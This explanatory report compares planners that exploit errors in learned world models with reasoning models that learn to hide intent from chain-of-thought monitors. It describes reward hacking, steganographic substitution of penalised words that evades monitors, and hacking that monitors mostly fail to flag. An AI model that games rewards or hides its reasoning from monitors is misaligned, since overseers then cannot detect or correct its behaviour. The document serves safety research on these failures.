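# Planners that exploit world-model errors, compared with reasoning models that learn to hide intent

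## World models, reasoning traces and the question that links them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what state or observation will follow an action. An agent can use it to test a course of action before carrying it out. Researchers use world models to control robots, play games and forecast traffic around self-driving cars.

Reasoning models come from a different branch of the field. They are language models that write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before answering a question or taking an action.

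Planning agents and reasoning models both leave a trace that people might read for signs of trouble. The planning agent produces a forecast of what its actions will lead to, and the reasoning model produces text. Penalising traces that look bad is an obvious next step, but it is an open question what a planning agent would learn from this. Reasoning models under such penalties have kept misbehaving while their text stopped showing it, and planners are known to drift towards plans that their world model gets wrong.

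### Planning inside a learned model

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) presents the basic loop as classical model-predictive control, which engineers have used since the 1950s, except that the agent learns both the model and the cost function.

The world model learns from records of a state, an action and the state that came next. Training adjusts its parameters until it can predict the next state from the current state and the action. LeCun writes this as s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

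Planning starts with a perception module, which turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. The planner, the procedure that picks actions, proposes a sequence a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses each predicted state to predict the next until the sequence ends. The predicted states, with their rewards or costs, form a rollout. A cost module assigns each predicted state a cost, C(s[t]), and adds up the costs. The planner changes the sequence to lower the total, either by following the gradient of the cost back through the world model or by searching over many candidates. When it has a good sequence, the agent carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. If the world turns out differently from the forecast, the model needs correcting, a point LeCun repeats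 in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

In an invented example used later in this report, a warehouse robot has to deliver a crate, and its planner compares two routes. The short route has a predicted reward of 10, but in its rollout the robot hits a worker on a walkway. The long route has a predicted reward of 7 and no collision. A planner that scores speed alone takes the short route. If the designers add a penalty on predicted harm, subtracting 5 points for a predicted collision, the short route's score falls to 5 and the planner takes the long one. Most of the literature describes planners as maximising rewards, while LeCun describes them as minimising costs; only the sign differs.

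A model-free agent instead has a policy, a function that maps states directly to actions, and improves it by acting and observing the reward. LeCun objects that nobody can compute a gradient through the real world, so the agent has to try many slightly different actions, which is slow and can be dangerous. Another drawback is that the agent produces no forecast for an inspector to examine.

An agent with a world model does not necessarily make a forecast when it acts, either. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates planning with a model from learning in imagination. PlaNet, an early system that worked from camera pixels, planned by searching over rollouts each time it had to act. Its successor, Dreamer, learned in imagination, using large numbers of imagined trajectories to train a policy. Such a policy may never use the model again once it is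 deployed, though it can keep whatever biases it picked up from the model. LeCun's design allows for both approaches. Because planning takes a lot of computation, the agent can train a policy to imitate the planner's choices and then act on the policy alone. There would then be rollouts to read during training but not in deployment.

### Chains of thought and their monitors

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During the computation of each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers and cannot return to an earlier one. For a longer calculation, a reasoning model has to write intermediate results into its trace and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks the trace, or chain of thought, serves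 as working memory, and that people can by default understand it because the model learned its language from human writing.

Developers train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a numerical reward. In the pure outcome-based form, the reward depends only on the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and the chain of thought only has to help produce that result. Korbak and colleagues see a safety benefit in this, because training puts much less pressure on the reasoning to look acceptable than on the final output. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training would punish in the output. Some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in their reward function, a behaviour known as reward hacking.

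A monitor is a person or, more often, a second model that reads the trace and judges whether it shows misbehaviour. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the trace what the system is doing. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect some monitorability. The model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones even when it doesn't have to. The second reason is much weaker, because a habit can disappear in training. The first is also limited, because the reasoning the model has to write out may look innocent while the incriminating part takes place inside the network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore treats monitoring as one layer of defence among several, and concedes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that monitoring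 will miss harms that need no complex reasoning.

### Do world models make agents easier to inspect?

A separate world model seems more useful for interpreting an agent than a written reasoning trace, because the planner cannot choose without the model's forecast. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post on the 2022 paper, argues that "Interpretability becomes much easier" because the agent plans explicitly with a model whose only job is prediction. The post adds that this depends on people being able to make sense of the model's hidden states.

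LeCun's own promise is a different one. In the 2022 paper the cost module has a part that no learning can alter, and the designers can place safety guardrails there. Slides by LeCun (2024) call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In August 2025 LeCun repeated the idea under the name of objective-driven AI, with low-level rules such as "Don't run people over", as reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. The diagrams in LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, attach guardrail costs to the predicted states along a plan. And at the lecture that went with those slides, LeCun called acting without a forecast "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). (LeCun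 has a stake in the matter: AMI Labs, the company LeCun chairs, has raised over $1 billion to build such agents.)

This kind of control requires the cost module to evaluate predicted states, but it doesn't require that a person can read them. The design LeCun prefers makes them harder to read. In his slides, he insists that world models should predict in an abstract representation space that leaves out irrelevant or unpredictable detail, rather than be simulators or video generators. A predicted state is then a list of numbers whose meaning nobody fixed in advance.

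How much an inspector can see therefore depends on the type of model. Wang and colleagues note that in compact latent models like Dreamer, the physical content of a state may not be directly visible. Models that generate images or video are easier to inspect, but a convincing picture can show incorrect physics. Models that predict objects or occupied space make the geometry explicit but can still miss a rare or hidden object. Systems like MuZero predict only the quantities their search needs, such as reward and value. Two situations may be identical for predicting reward but differ in a fact that matters for safety, and a model that learned only the task does not need to distinguish them.

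The other well-known proponents treat legibility as something engineers have to build. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a world model is combined with a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects mathematically, and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification according to the model. Because the verifier's result depends on the world model, that model "ideally should be interpretable and understandable", and its relevant parts should be "auditable or monitorable at run time". The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator reaches Level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited reach Level 3. On this scale, a system like Dreamer would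 rank near the bottom.

Dalrymple and colleagues also admit that legibility may reduce accuracy, especially when the model has to predict people. They deal with imperfect models by including the error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification inside the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90%. For the guarantee to apply, ε has to hold for the states that the plan actually visits, and the planner chooses those states.

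The more recent *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (2026) likewise proposes models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". The agent would build a symbolic abstraction alongside the predictive model as it learns. The paper is a research vision that points to partial results. These texts suggest that a world model gives inspectors a definite place to look. Making its contents readable is a separate engineering problem, and the designs now attracting the most money do not prioritize it.

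### Reading a trace and optimising against it

If the trace is readable, a safety team can learn from it and leave the system unchanged, or it can feed its verdict back into the process that produced the trace, so that traces with a bad verdict become rarer. The second option is optimising against the trace, and it changes how reliable later traces are as evidence.

For reasoning models, the two are hard to separate. The clearest case is a reward computed from the chain of thought itself, which Korbak and colleagues call direct supervision. They also list indirect ways that training can affect the reasoning. If the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce both the reasoning and the answer, training the answers to look good can alter the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may be influenced by it. And a developer who uses a monitor to find and repair faulty training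 tasks may, over several training runs, select for models that the monitor does not catch. Frontier Model Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing them, because outside readers would create pressure to tidy them up. Both groups accept that supervising the reasoning might be worth the loss.

The problem is starker in planning because a guardrail cost is part of the total that the planner minimises, so the planner optimises against the guardrail every time it plans. The design has no read-only stage. Engineers could add one by letting the planner choose without any penalty, having a monitor check the winning rollout and stopping the robot if the rollout is bad. But if the monitor instead sends the planner back for new plans until one passes, it becomes a filter in a search. The more plans it filters,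 the more likely it is that the one that passes does so because of the monitor's blind spots. Dalrymple and colleagues show some awareness of this kind of pressure by requiring a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimisation has a point at which to stop.

### The harm or the prediction of harm

Write R̂(a) for the reward that the rollout of plan a predicts, Ĥ(a) for the harm it predicts, and H(a) for the harm the plan would really do. A planner under a penalty of strength λ picks the plan with the highest value of

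R̂(a) − λĤ(a).

The formula does not include the real harm H(a). If predicted and real harm agree for every plan the planner considers, the penalty works as intended. If they disagree for some plans, a plan can avoid the penalty either by doing no harm or by doing harm that the model fails to predict.

Adding a third route to the warehouse example shows the difference. This route runs behind tall shelving, where the robot's internal state no longer includes the position of a worker. Wang and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's model forgets an obstacle that is out of sight and so predicts a clear path. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 9 and no harm for the third route, although in reality the robot would hit the worker. Without the penalty, the three routes score 10, 7 and 9. The planner picks the first, and anyone who reads the rollout can see the predicted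 collision. With the penalty, they score 5, 7 and 9. The planner picks the third, and the worker is still in danger, but the rollout no longer shows it. This is a missed harm, meaning a plan that does harm in reality but whose rollout shows none.

The numbers are chosen to illustrate the point, and with a different set the robot would take the long, safe route. How often real planners find a third route is an empirical question.

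Similarly, when training penalises a reasoning model for text that reveals cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without revealing it in the trace. The second outcome is called obfuscation, and it makes the misbehaviour harder to detect. The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| | Agent with a world model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| What the system chooses | A sequence of actions, through search or a trained policy | An answer or action, together with the text that precedes it |
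| What trace it shows | The rollout of predicted states and rewards | The chain of thought |
| Who judges the trace | A cost function; possibly also a person or a second model | A monitor, usually a second model |
| What the penalty changes | The ranking of plans; the weights too, if a policy trains on the rollouts | The weights, and through them both later behaviour and later text |
| What failure looks like | Missed harm | Obfuscation |

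## How planners come to exploit errors in a learned world model

In the warehouse example, the planner took the route behind the shelving because the world model had lost track of the worker there. The planner was not looking for such errors, but choosing plans by their scores is enough to favour those that the model rates too highly. Researchers use the term "model exploitation" when optimisation inside an imperfect world model produces behaviour that scores well in the model but performs badly in reality.

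### The best-looking plan

Suppose a planner compares N plans that all have the same true value. The world model's prediction for each plan is that value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The prediction for a randomly chosen plan is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, the prediction for the chosen plan is too high by about 1.5s when N is 10, 2.5s when N is 100, and 3.2s when N is 1,000. For example, if every route through a warehouse is worth 7 points and s is 1 point, the highest prediction among 1,000 routes will be about 10.2 points on average.

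This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of why planners with visual world models fail, approximates the overrating as s√(2 log N), which is slightly too high at these sizes (3.7s for 1,000 plans). The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans and in direct proportion to the model's error. It can occur even if the planner doesn't know where the model is wrong and doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

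If the plans are equally good, the chosen one does worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing by choosing it. If they differ, selection favors both higher true values and larger overestimates. When the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t, error accounts on average for a share s²/(s² + t²) of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan. If s equals t, half of the lead is real on average. A wider search therefore tends to find plans that are both better and more overrated.

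The problem gets worse when the model's errors are larger in some places than in others, as they will be in any model trained on limited data. Suppose that of 1,000 equally good plans, 990 stay in familiar situations, where s is 1, and 10 lead somewhere unfamiliar, where s is 4. On average, the model overrates the highest-rated of the 990 by about 3.2 and the highest-rated of the 10 by about 6.2. The planner will pick an unfamiliar plan about nine times out of ten, although such plans make up only 1% of the options. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of the data's support, meaning the range of action sequences and predicted states that the training data covered. A planner that only minimises predicted cost will choose a plan outside that range whenever its predicted cost is lower.

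Planners seldom choose from a fixed list. A common search procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best few and draws the next batch around those. The planner that Jia and colleagues studied draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 evaluations per plan. If an early batch includes sequences from a region that the model overrates, later batches will concentrate there. The simple arithmetic assumes a list fixed in advance, so Jia and colleagues treat their formulas as predictions to test on such a planner, not as guarantees. Errors that affect all plans equally do not affect which plan is chosen, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

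### An agent trained inside its own simulation

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known demonstration. The agent played a version of the video game Doom in which it had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters on the far side of a room. Its score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100. An average above 750 over 100 consecutive rounds counted as solving the task.

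One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. The world model learned from episodes of random play to predict the next list and whether the agent would die. A small controller, a single linear layer, turned the compressed frame and the world model's internal state into an action. An evolutionary algorithm then improved the controller by trying variants and favouring those that survived longest. This training took place entirely inside the world model, which stood in for the game. Ha and Schmidhuber put the controller into the real game only after the training was finished.

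The world model produced a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the draws from it were. At a low temperature, the simulation nearly always followed its most likely course. The average scores, with standard deviations, were as follows.

| Temperature | Score inside the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
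| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the limit inside the simulation, but in the real game it did no better than random play, which scored 210. The agent had found a way of moving that, in some rounds, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving. Movement has neither effect in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as having learned to win the world-modelled version of the game.

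Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their model was only approximate and could not even keep track of the number of monsters. The controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player the game engine's internal memory. The controller could search for movements that pushed the hidden state into a favourable condition, whether or not those movements made sense as play.

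More randomness made the exploit less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15 the agent scored higher in the real game than in the world model, and at 1.30 both scores dropped. The spreads are wide and this is a single game, but the gap between 2,086 in the world model and 193 in the real game is much larger than those spreads. Choosing an agent by its world-model score alone would have meant picking one of the two worst in the real game.

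### The ball that went through the cup

The Doom controller found its exploit over a long training run, but a planner that starts afresh at every step can find one too. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) showed this on five simulated control tasks, including catching a ball on a string in a cup, making a two-legged figure walk and getting a humanoid to stand.

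The world models were trained on 500 recorded episodes per task, taken from another agent at five stages of its training, so the data ranged from random movement to expert behaviour. The planner sampled 200 to 500 action sequences, planned 0.25 to 1.25 seconds ahead, and replanned 50 or 100 times a second. Lutter and colleagues tuned the planner with the true simulator and then kept its settings fixed, so any drop in performance after they swapped in a learned model was due to the model.

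On four of the five tasks, the learned models came close to the true simulator. With the ball and cup, however, the planner often tried to move the ball into the cup through the bottom. The model correctly predicted that the ball would collide with the cup when it was given a fixed sequence of actions. Only the planner's search turned up a sequence for which the model failed to predict the collision, so testing the model on ordinary trajectories would not have revealed the error.

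The humanoid was a clearer failure. Its models made visible errors even on fixed action sequences, and the planner found actions that let the figure float in mid-air.

Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward that the planner expected with the reward it then received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with the learned models, and for the humanoid it did so at almost every step. On the other tasks the most common discrepancy was zero, so exploitation occurred but was mostly mild. The tasks most prone to exploitation were those in which two moving bodies touch, where a tiny change in the action can abruptly change the outcome.

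One obvious remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random values. The planner averages the predicted reward over all of them, so a lucky error in one network counts for less. In the ball-and-cup task, an ensemble of deterministic models doubled the reward compared with a single network. On the other tasks the gain for such models was at most 20%, and going beyond five networks added little. The ball could still pass through the cup, and Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles "are not sufficient to prevent model exploitation". (Later work has tried uncertainty penalties, short rollouts and fresh data as well.)

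Their results also cast doubt on using prediction error to judge whether a model is safe to plan with. When they trained models to predict further ahead, the error kept falling, but beyond a certain point the reward fell as well. In the ball-and-cup task, the models that earned a high reward had ten times the prediction error of models that earned less. The one fact that matters in this task is that the ball cannot pass through the cup, and an average over test data gives it little weight. Predictions of the ball's path after a bounce can be quite wrong without doing any harm.

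### How much of the failure is exploitation?

A planner can fail without exploiting model errors, because it may never have tried a good plan. To check for this, Jia and colleagues take an action sequence known to solve the task after each failure and score it with the planner's own cost function. If the known solution scores better than every plan the planner tried, they call the failure a search failure, because the planner would have chosen that solution had the search found it. If any plan the planner tried scores at least as well as the known solution, they call it a scoring failure.

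On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search caused most failures, 29 of 34 with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. It also caused 19 of 25 failures in a navigation task called Wall. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the failures came from scoring instead, because the known solution never scored better than the plans the planner had tried. Two models trained on data from real robots also failed because of scoring in a simulated kitchen.

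On Metaworld, the problem was the world model's predictions rather than the cost function. Jia and colleagues measured how often the cost function ranked a successful attempt above a failed one. It did so 94% of the time when applied to the actual outcomes, but 54% of the time when applied to the world model's predictions, which is barely better than chance. In one case, the model predicted that a plan would open a door, and the plan scored higher than the known solution, but the door stayed half open.

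The selection arithmetic implies that more search should help little once the errors are large, and the measurements support this. Making the search four times as large brought the real outcome closer to the goal only where the failures came from the search, and clearly for only one of the models. On Metaworld, leaving the world model out of the decision worked better. Jia and colleagues retrieved stretches of recorded demonstrations that resembled the task and executed their average, which solved 127 of 168 new tasks. When the world model chose among the recordings, the planner solved at most 87. They also made the PushT models worse on purpose, by storing their numbers at lower precision and changing nothing else. The search failures turned into scoring failures, which is good evidence that the model's error causes the scoring failures.

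Two other recent papers attribute some planning failures to causes other than bad predictions. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reaches 94.0% of goals that are 25 steps away but only 26.0% of those 100 steps away. Of three versions of its world model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The paper attributes the failures to the objective that the planner optimises. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Vesessook and Yang found a timing mismatch in their planner, which scored each plan by its predicted final state but carried out only the first part before planning again. Scoring the predicted state at the end of that first part fixed the failure on two standard tasks, but not on a navigation task with a deceptive layout. On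 that task, the best single cost function reached 26.5% success, while an approach that used intermediate waypoints reached between 78.8% and 92.7%.

Some planners show little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents a planner that starts from a few action sequences proposed by a trained policy and improves each by following the gradient of the predicted return back through the world model. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright. Spieler and Behnke think the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the rollouts are short and the agent replans at every step, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes.

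The amount of optimisation may matter too. The version of Dream-MPC built on Dreamer evaluates the world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for the older planner PlaNet. If the errors were normal and independent, choosing the best of its five candidates would inflate the prediction by only about 1.2 standard deviations, though the gradient step would inflate it somewhat further. In a separate test on three tasks, including Acrobot Swingup, more optimisation steps and longer horizons sometimes made performance worse. Spieler and Behnke suspect that an inaccurate model is the cause.

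This is weak evidence of safety, because the comparison covers one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and the agent averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000. Spieler and Behnke used a harder task, making a simulated dog run, to study the learned estimates of long-run value that such planners add to the end of each rollout. With a standard search-based planner, these estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. So the estimates are not always consistently too high, even when a planner has many chances to select overestimates.

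### Why an imperfect model nearly always reverses some ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines mathematically whether a more accurate model would end the problem. The paper assumes a finite number of states and actions. A policy π sets the probability of each action in each state. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The real environment and the learned model share the same reward function and differ only in the rules for what follows an action, written T for the real environment and T′ for the model.

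The paper calls T and T′ exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Under this definition, a model is exploitable if it ranks a policy π′ above a policy π that is actually better. Only the order matters, so a model that undervalues every policy by the same large amount is not exploitable. Even small errors can make a model exploitable if they reverse the order of two policies.

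The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable on large sets of policies unless the model gives every policy the same value or ranks all policies in exactly the order of their real values. A set is large if it contains some policy together with every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities.

The proof compares two directions in which a policy can change: the one that improves its value fastest in reality and the one that improves it fastest in the model. If these directions differ, some small change makes the policy better in reality and worse in the model, so the original and changed policies form a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs therefore requires the two directions to match at every policy, and the paper proves that the model and reality then agree on the whole ranking. This last step works because the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities,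 and for such functions, agreement in a small region forces agreement everywhere.

Limiting the agent to sensible behaviour does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The situation is less clear with a finite list of policies, like the three routes in the warehouse. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, a finite list always allows an imperfect substitute reward that never reverses the ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this guarantee does not carry over to world models. In its counterexample, every possible world model ranks the task's three policies in the same order, which rules out exploitation as well as an imperfect but harmless ranking. The paper leaves open which finite lists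 are safe.

### From model exploitation to reward hacking

The definition is modelled on the one Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking. In their definition, the rules of the world stay fixed while the reward function varies, and a pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite order. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking.

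Each policy has a count of how often it takes each action in each state in the real world, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. In a reversed pair, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the model. For such a pair, we can define a new reward function R′ that gives each state and action a reward equal to the count for π′ minus the count for π. Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive. Under the true reward, π is still better, so the two reward functions rank the pair in opposite orders in the real world, with no world model involved.

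A wrong model can thus affect the ranking of two policies in the same way as a wrong reward. But R′ depends on the particular pair and need not reproduce the rest of the model's ranking.

An agent with a perfect world model can still hack its reward. Suppose that, in every state, the designers want the agent to press button 1, but the reward they wrote is higher for button 2. The intended and written rewards rank the buttons differently, so the pair is hackable. Neither reward depends on what happens after the agent presses a button, so an error in a world model could not have caused the difference.

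### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Tiny reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper adds a tolerance ε. A reversal counts only if one policy's return is higher by more than ε in the real environment and the other's is higher by more than ε in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 equals the reward from one perfect step.

The model's error δ is the largest share of probability that it assigns wrongly in any single prediction, over all states and actions. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. The paper shows that no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon does not exceed

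H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For a tolerance of 1, the safe effective horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. That gives 11 steps for an error of 0.01 and 101 steps for an error of 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

An invented example, based on the paper's worst case, shows where the limit comes from. A machine earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. In reality, button A keeps it running, and each press of button B has a 0.01 probability of breaking it permanently. The learned model swaps the two buttons. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is really worth 11 points and always pressing B is worth 11/1.1, or 10. The model swaps these values too, so it rates B exactly 1 point above A, when A is really 1 point better. At any longer horizon the difference exceeds the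 tolerance, so no formula that uses only ε and δ could guarantee a longer safe horizon.

The formula is hard to use as a guarantee for a learned network because δ is the worst-case error, not the average. If the model confidently predicts even one wrong next state, such as a ball passing through a solid cup, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 shrinks to 2 steps.

However, the guarantee is often far too cautious. The paper compares three-state examples at an effective horizon of 10. In one, δ is 0.81 and the largest reversal is 0.66, although the formula allows up to 8.79. In another, the model is closer to reality, with a δ of 0.64, but the largest reversal is 4.35. The harm an error does depends on which policies it affects, and δ does not measure that.

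### What the theorem leaves open

A model can contain a reversed pair without the planner ever choosing the wrong policy. Suppose the true ranking of three policies, from best to worst, is A, C, B, and the model ranks them A, B, C. The model is exploitable by the paper's definition because it reverses B and C, but a planner that picks the policy the model ranks highest will still pick A, the best policy. The theorem doesn't establish how many pairs are reversed or whether a particular search will end at one of them. Those questions have to be tested by experiment, and the results so far differ by task. The Doom agent found a major error, while Dream-MPC seems to have found little to exploit on its pendulum task.

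The theorem does not involve concealment either, since the definition compares total values, not what someone would see in a rollout. A model may overrate a plan because it exaggerates the robot's speed or because it leaves out a collision. The definition does not distinguish these cases, though only the missing collision would cause an inspector reading the rollout to miss a harm.

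## How reasoning models come to hide what they are doing

A planner can miss a harm without any pressure to hide it. Researchers have studied concealment in reasoning models by training a model until it misbehaves, then counting how often a monitor that reads its chain of thought detects the misbehaviour. Some of these experiments penalise the reasoning during training, and others reward only the final answer. Developers have also accidentally graded reasoning while training commercial models.

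### Penalising words in the reasoning

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can lead the model to obfuscate its reasoning (reported in Yan and Hewitt, 2026, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Korbak and colleagues say more cautiously that such training "might" make the reasoning less faithful.

When incriminating text disappears but the behaviour stays, the text may no longer affect what the model does. Or the model may be doing the work inside the network while it writes words whose choice makes no difference. Or the words may still carry the information in a form that the monitor does not recognise. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, set out to show that this last case can occur. They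 call reasoning "load-bearing" if the model solves the task using the specific words it wrote.

Skaf and colleagues used the training reward r = r_task − p_CoT, where r_task depended on whether the final answer was correct and p_CoT was a penalty for forbidden strings in the chain of thought. The monitor was a program that searched the text for those strings. The researchers chose strings that the model would normally need for the task.

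In the first task, a three-billion-parameter language model multiplied two numbers and was penalized for using words and symbols for multiplication. The researchers extended the list of penalized strings twice, eventually to about 70. Each time, the model settled on a notation not on the list and kept multiplying by the same method.

In the second task, the model was told which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each later flip landed on the same side as the one before, and it had to name the final side. The penalty applied to the names of the two sides. In successful runs, the model replaced the names with other marks and still solved the task.

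To test whether the model used these marks, Skaf and colleagues wrote the beginning of its reasoning themselves. On 320 problems, they inserted a mark that always stood for the same side of the coin, whichever side was correct. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, but stayed at 98% with a neutral opening that contained no mark. A mark that always stands for the same side is right about half the time, so this drop is roughly what one would expect if the model relied on the mark. Its answers still depended on its reasoning, although the monitor no longer detected that reasoning. The effect was not easy to produce, however, as only one of three training runs in the main experiment converged within six hours.

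The third experiment tested how far the habit generalises. A larger model answered questions about what characters in a story believed or intended, and was penalised for using the characters' names. The test stories included names that had never appeared in training. As training went on, the model used fewer names and more substitutes in both the training and test stories, and the substitutes appeared in the test stories almost as soon as the penalties began. So the model had learned to replace names in general, rather than memorising a replacement for each penalised name. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly constant overall, though they dipped when it had almost stopped using names and recovered as it used more substitutes. Its use of real names then levelled off well above zero.

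These tasks contain no misbehaviour. The model had a legitimate use for every penalised word, and a search for fixed strings is a much weaker monitor than a language model. Names are also a clearly defined category, and Skaf and colleagues leave open whether concealment learned on harmless material would carry over to reward hacking. They did show that a penalty on wording can leave the reasoning behind it intact. Disguising reasoning as text about something else is harder. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that on most tasks models learned to do this only from worked examples, if at all, though on one convenient task they also learned it by other methods.

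### When training rewards only the answer

Developers could respond by leaving the chain of thought alone and rewarding only results. Yan and Hewitt tested whether that is enough to keep the reasoning informative under reward misspecification, in which the reward favours something other than what the instruction asks for. They consider some misspecification unavoidable, because nobody can check every aspect of a complex task.

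The models were trained in pairs that shared a base model and prompts, but one model in each pair received a reward that matched the instruction and the other a reward that contradicted it. Neither reward took the chain of thought into account, so any difference in how well a monitor could read the two models was due to the reward on the answer.

The experiment used three base models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano) and three tasks, with three training runs for each combination. In the length task, the model had to stay within a word limit. Yan and Hewitt set the limit so that about nine in ten of the base model's ordinary responses would have met it. In the judging task, the model divided a preference score between a response by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. People had rated the two responses equally good, so the correct reward favoured an even split, while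 the faulty one favoured giving Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, the model received the faulty reward only for programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.6 Luna, received the instruction, the question and the chain of thought, and judged whether the monitored model was pursuing some other aim. The table gives averages over the three base models at the end of training.

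| Task | Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | Hack rate, controls | Hack rate, faulty reward | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Preferring Gemini's response | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing only some of the tests | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

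Across all tasks, the models with a faulty reward hacked 87% of the time, compared with 5% for the controls. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking answers.

The score in the last column comes from OpenAI's research on monitorability and takes false alarms into account. It is

C × √(A × B),

where A is the share of non-hacking answers from the faulty-reward model that the monitor leaves unflagged, and B is the share of all the control model's answers that it leaves unflagged. C is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, adjusted for hacks that would have happened anyway. In the coding task, for example, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time under the faulty reward and 15% under the correct one. About 78% of its hacks are therefore attributable to the faulty reward, and a monitor that flags 78% of them gets the full value of 1 for C. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one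 that flags nothing. The average over all models and tasks was 0.13.

A second score measures whether the monitor can tell which of the two rewards a model was trained on, even from answers that contain no hack. This score averaged 0.17.

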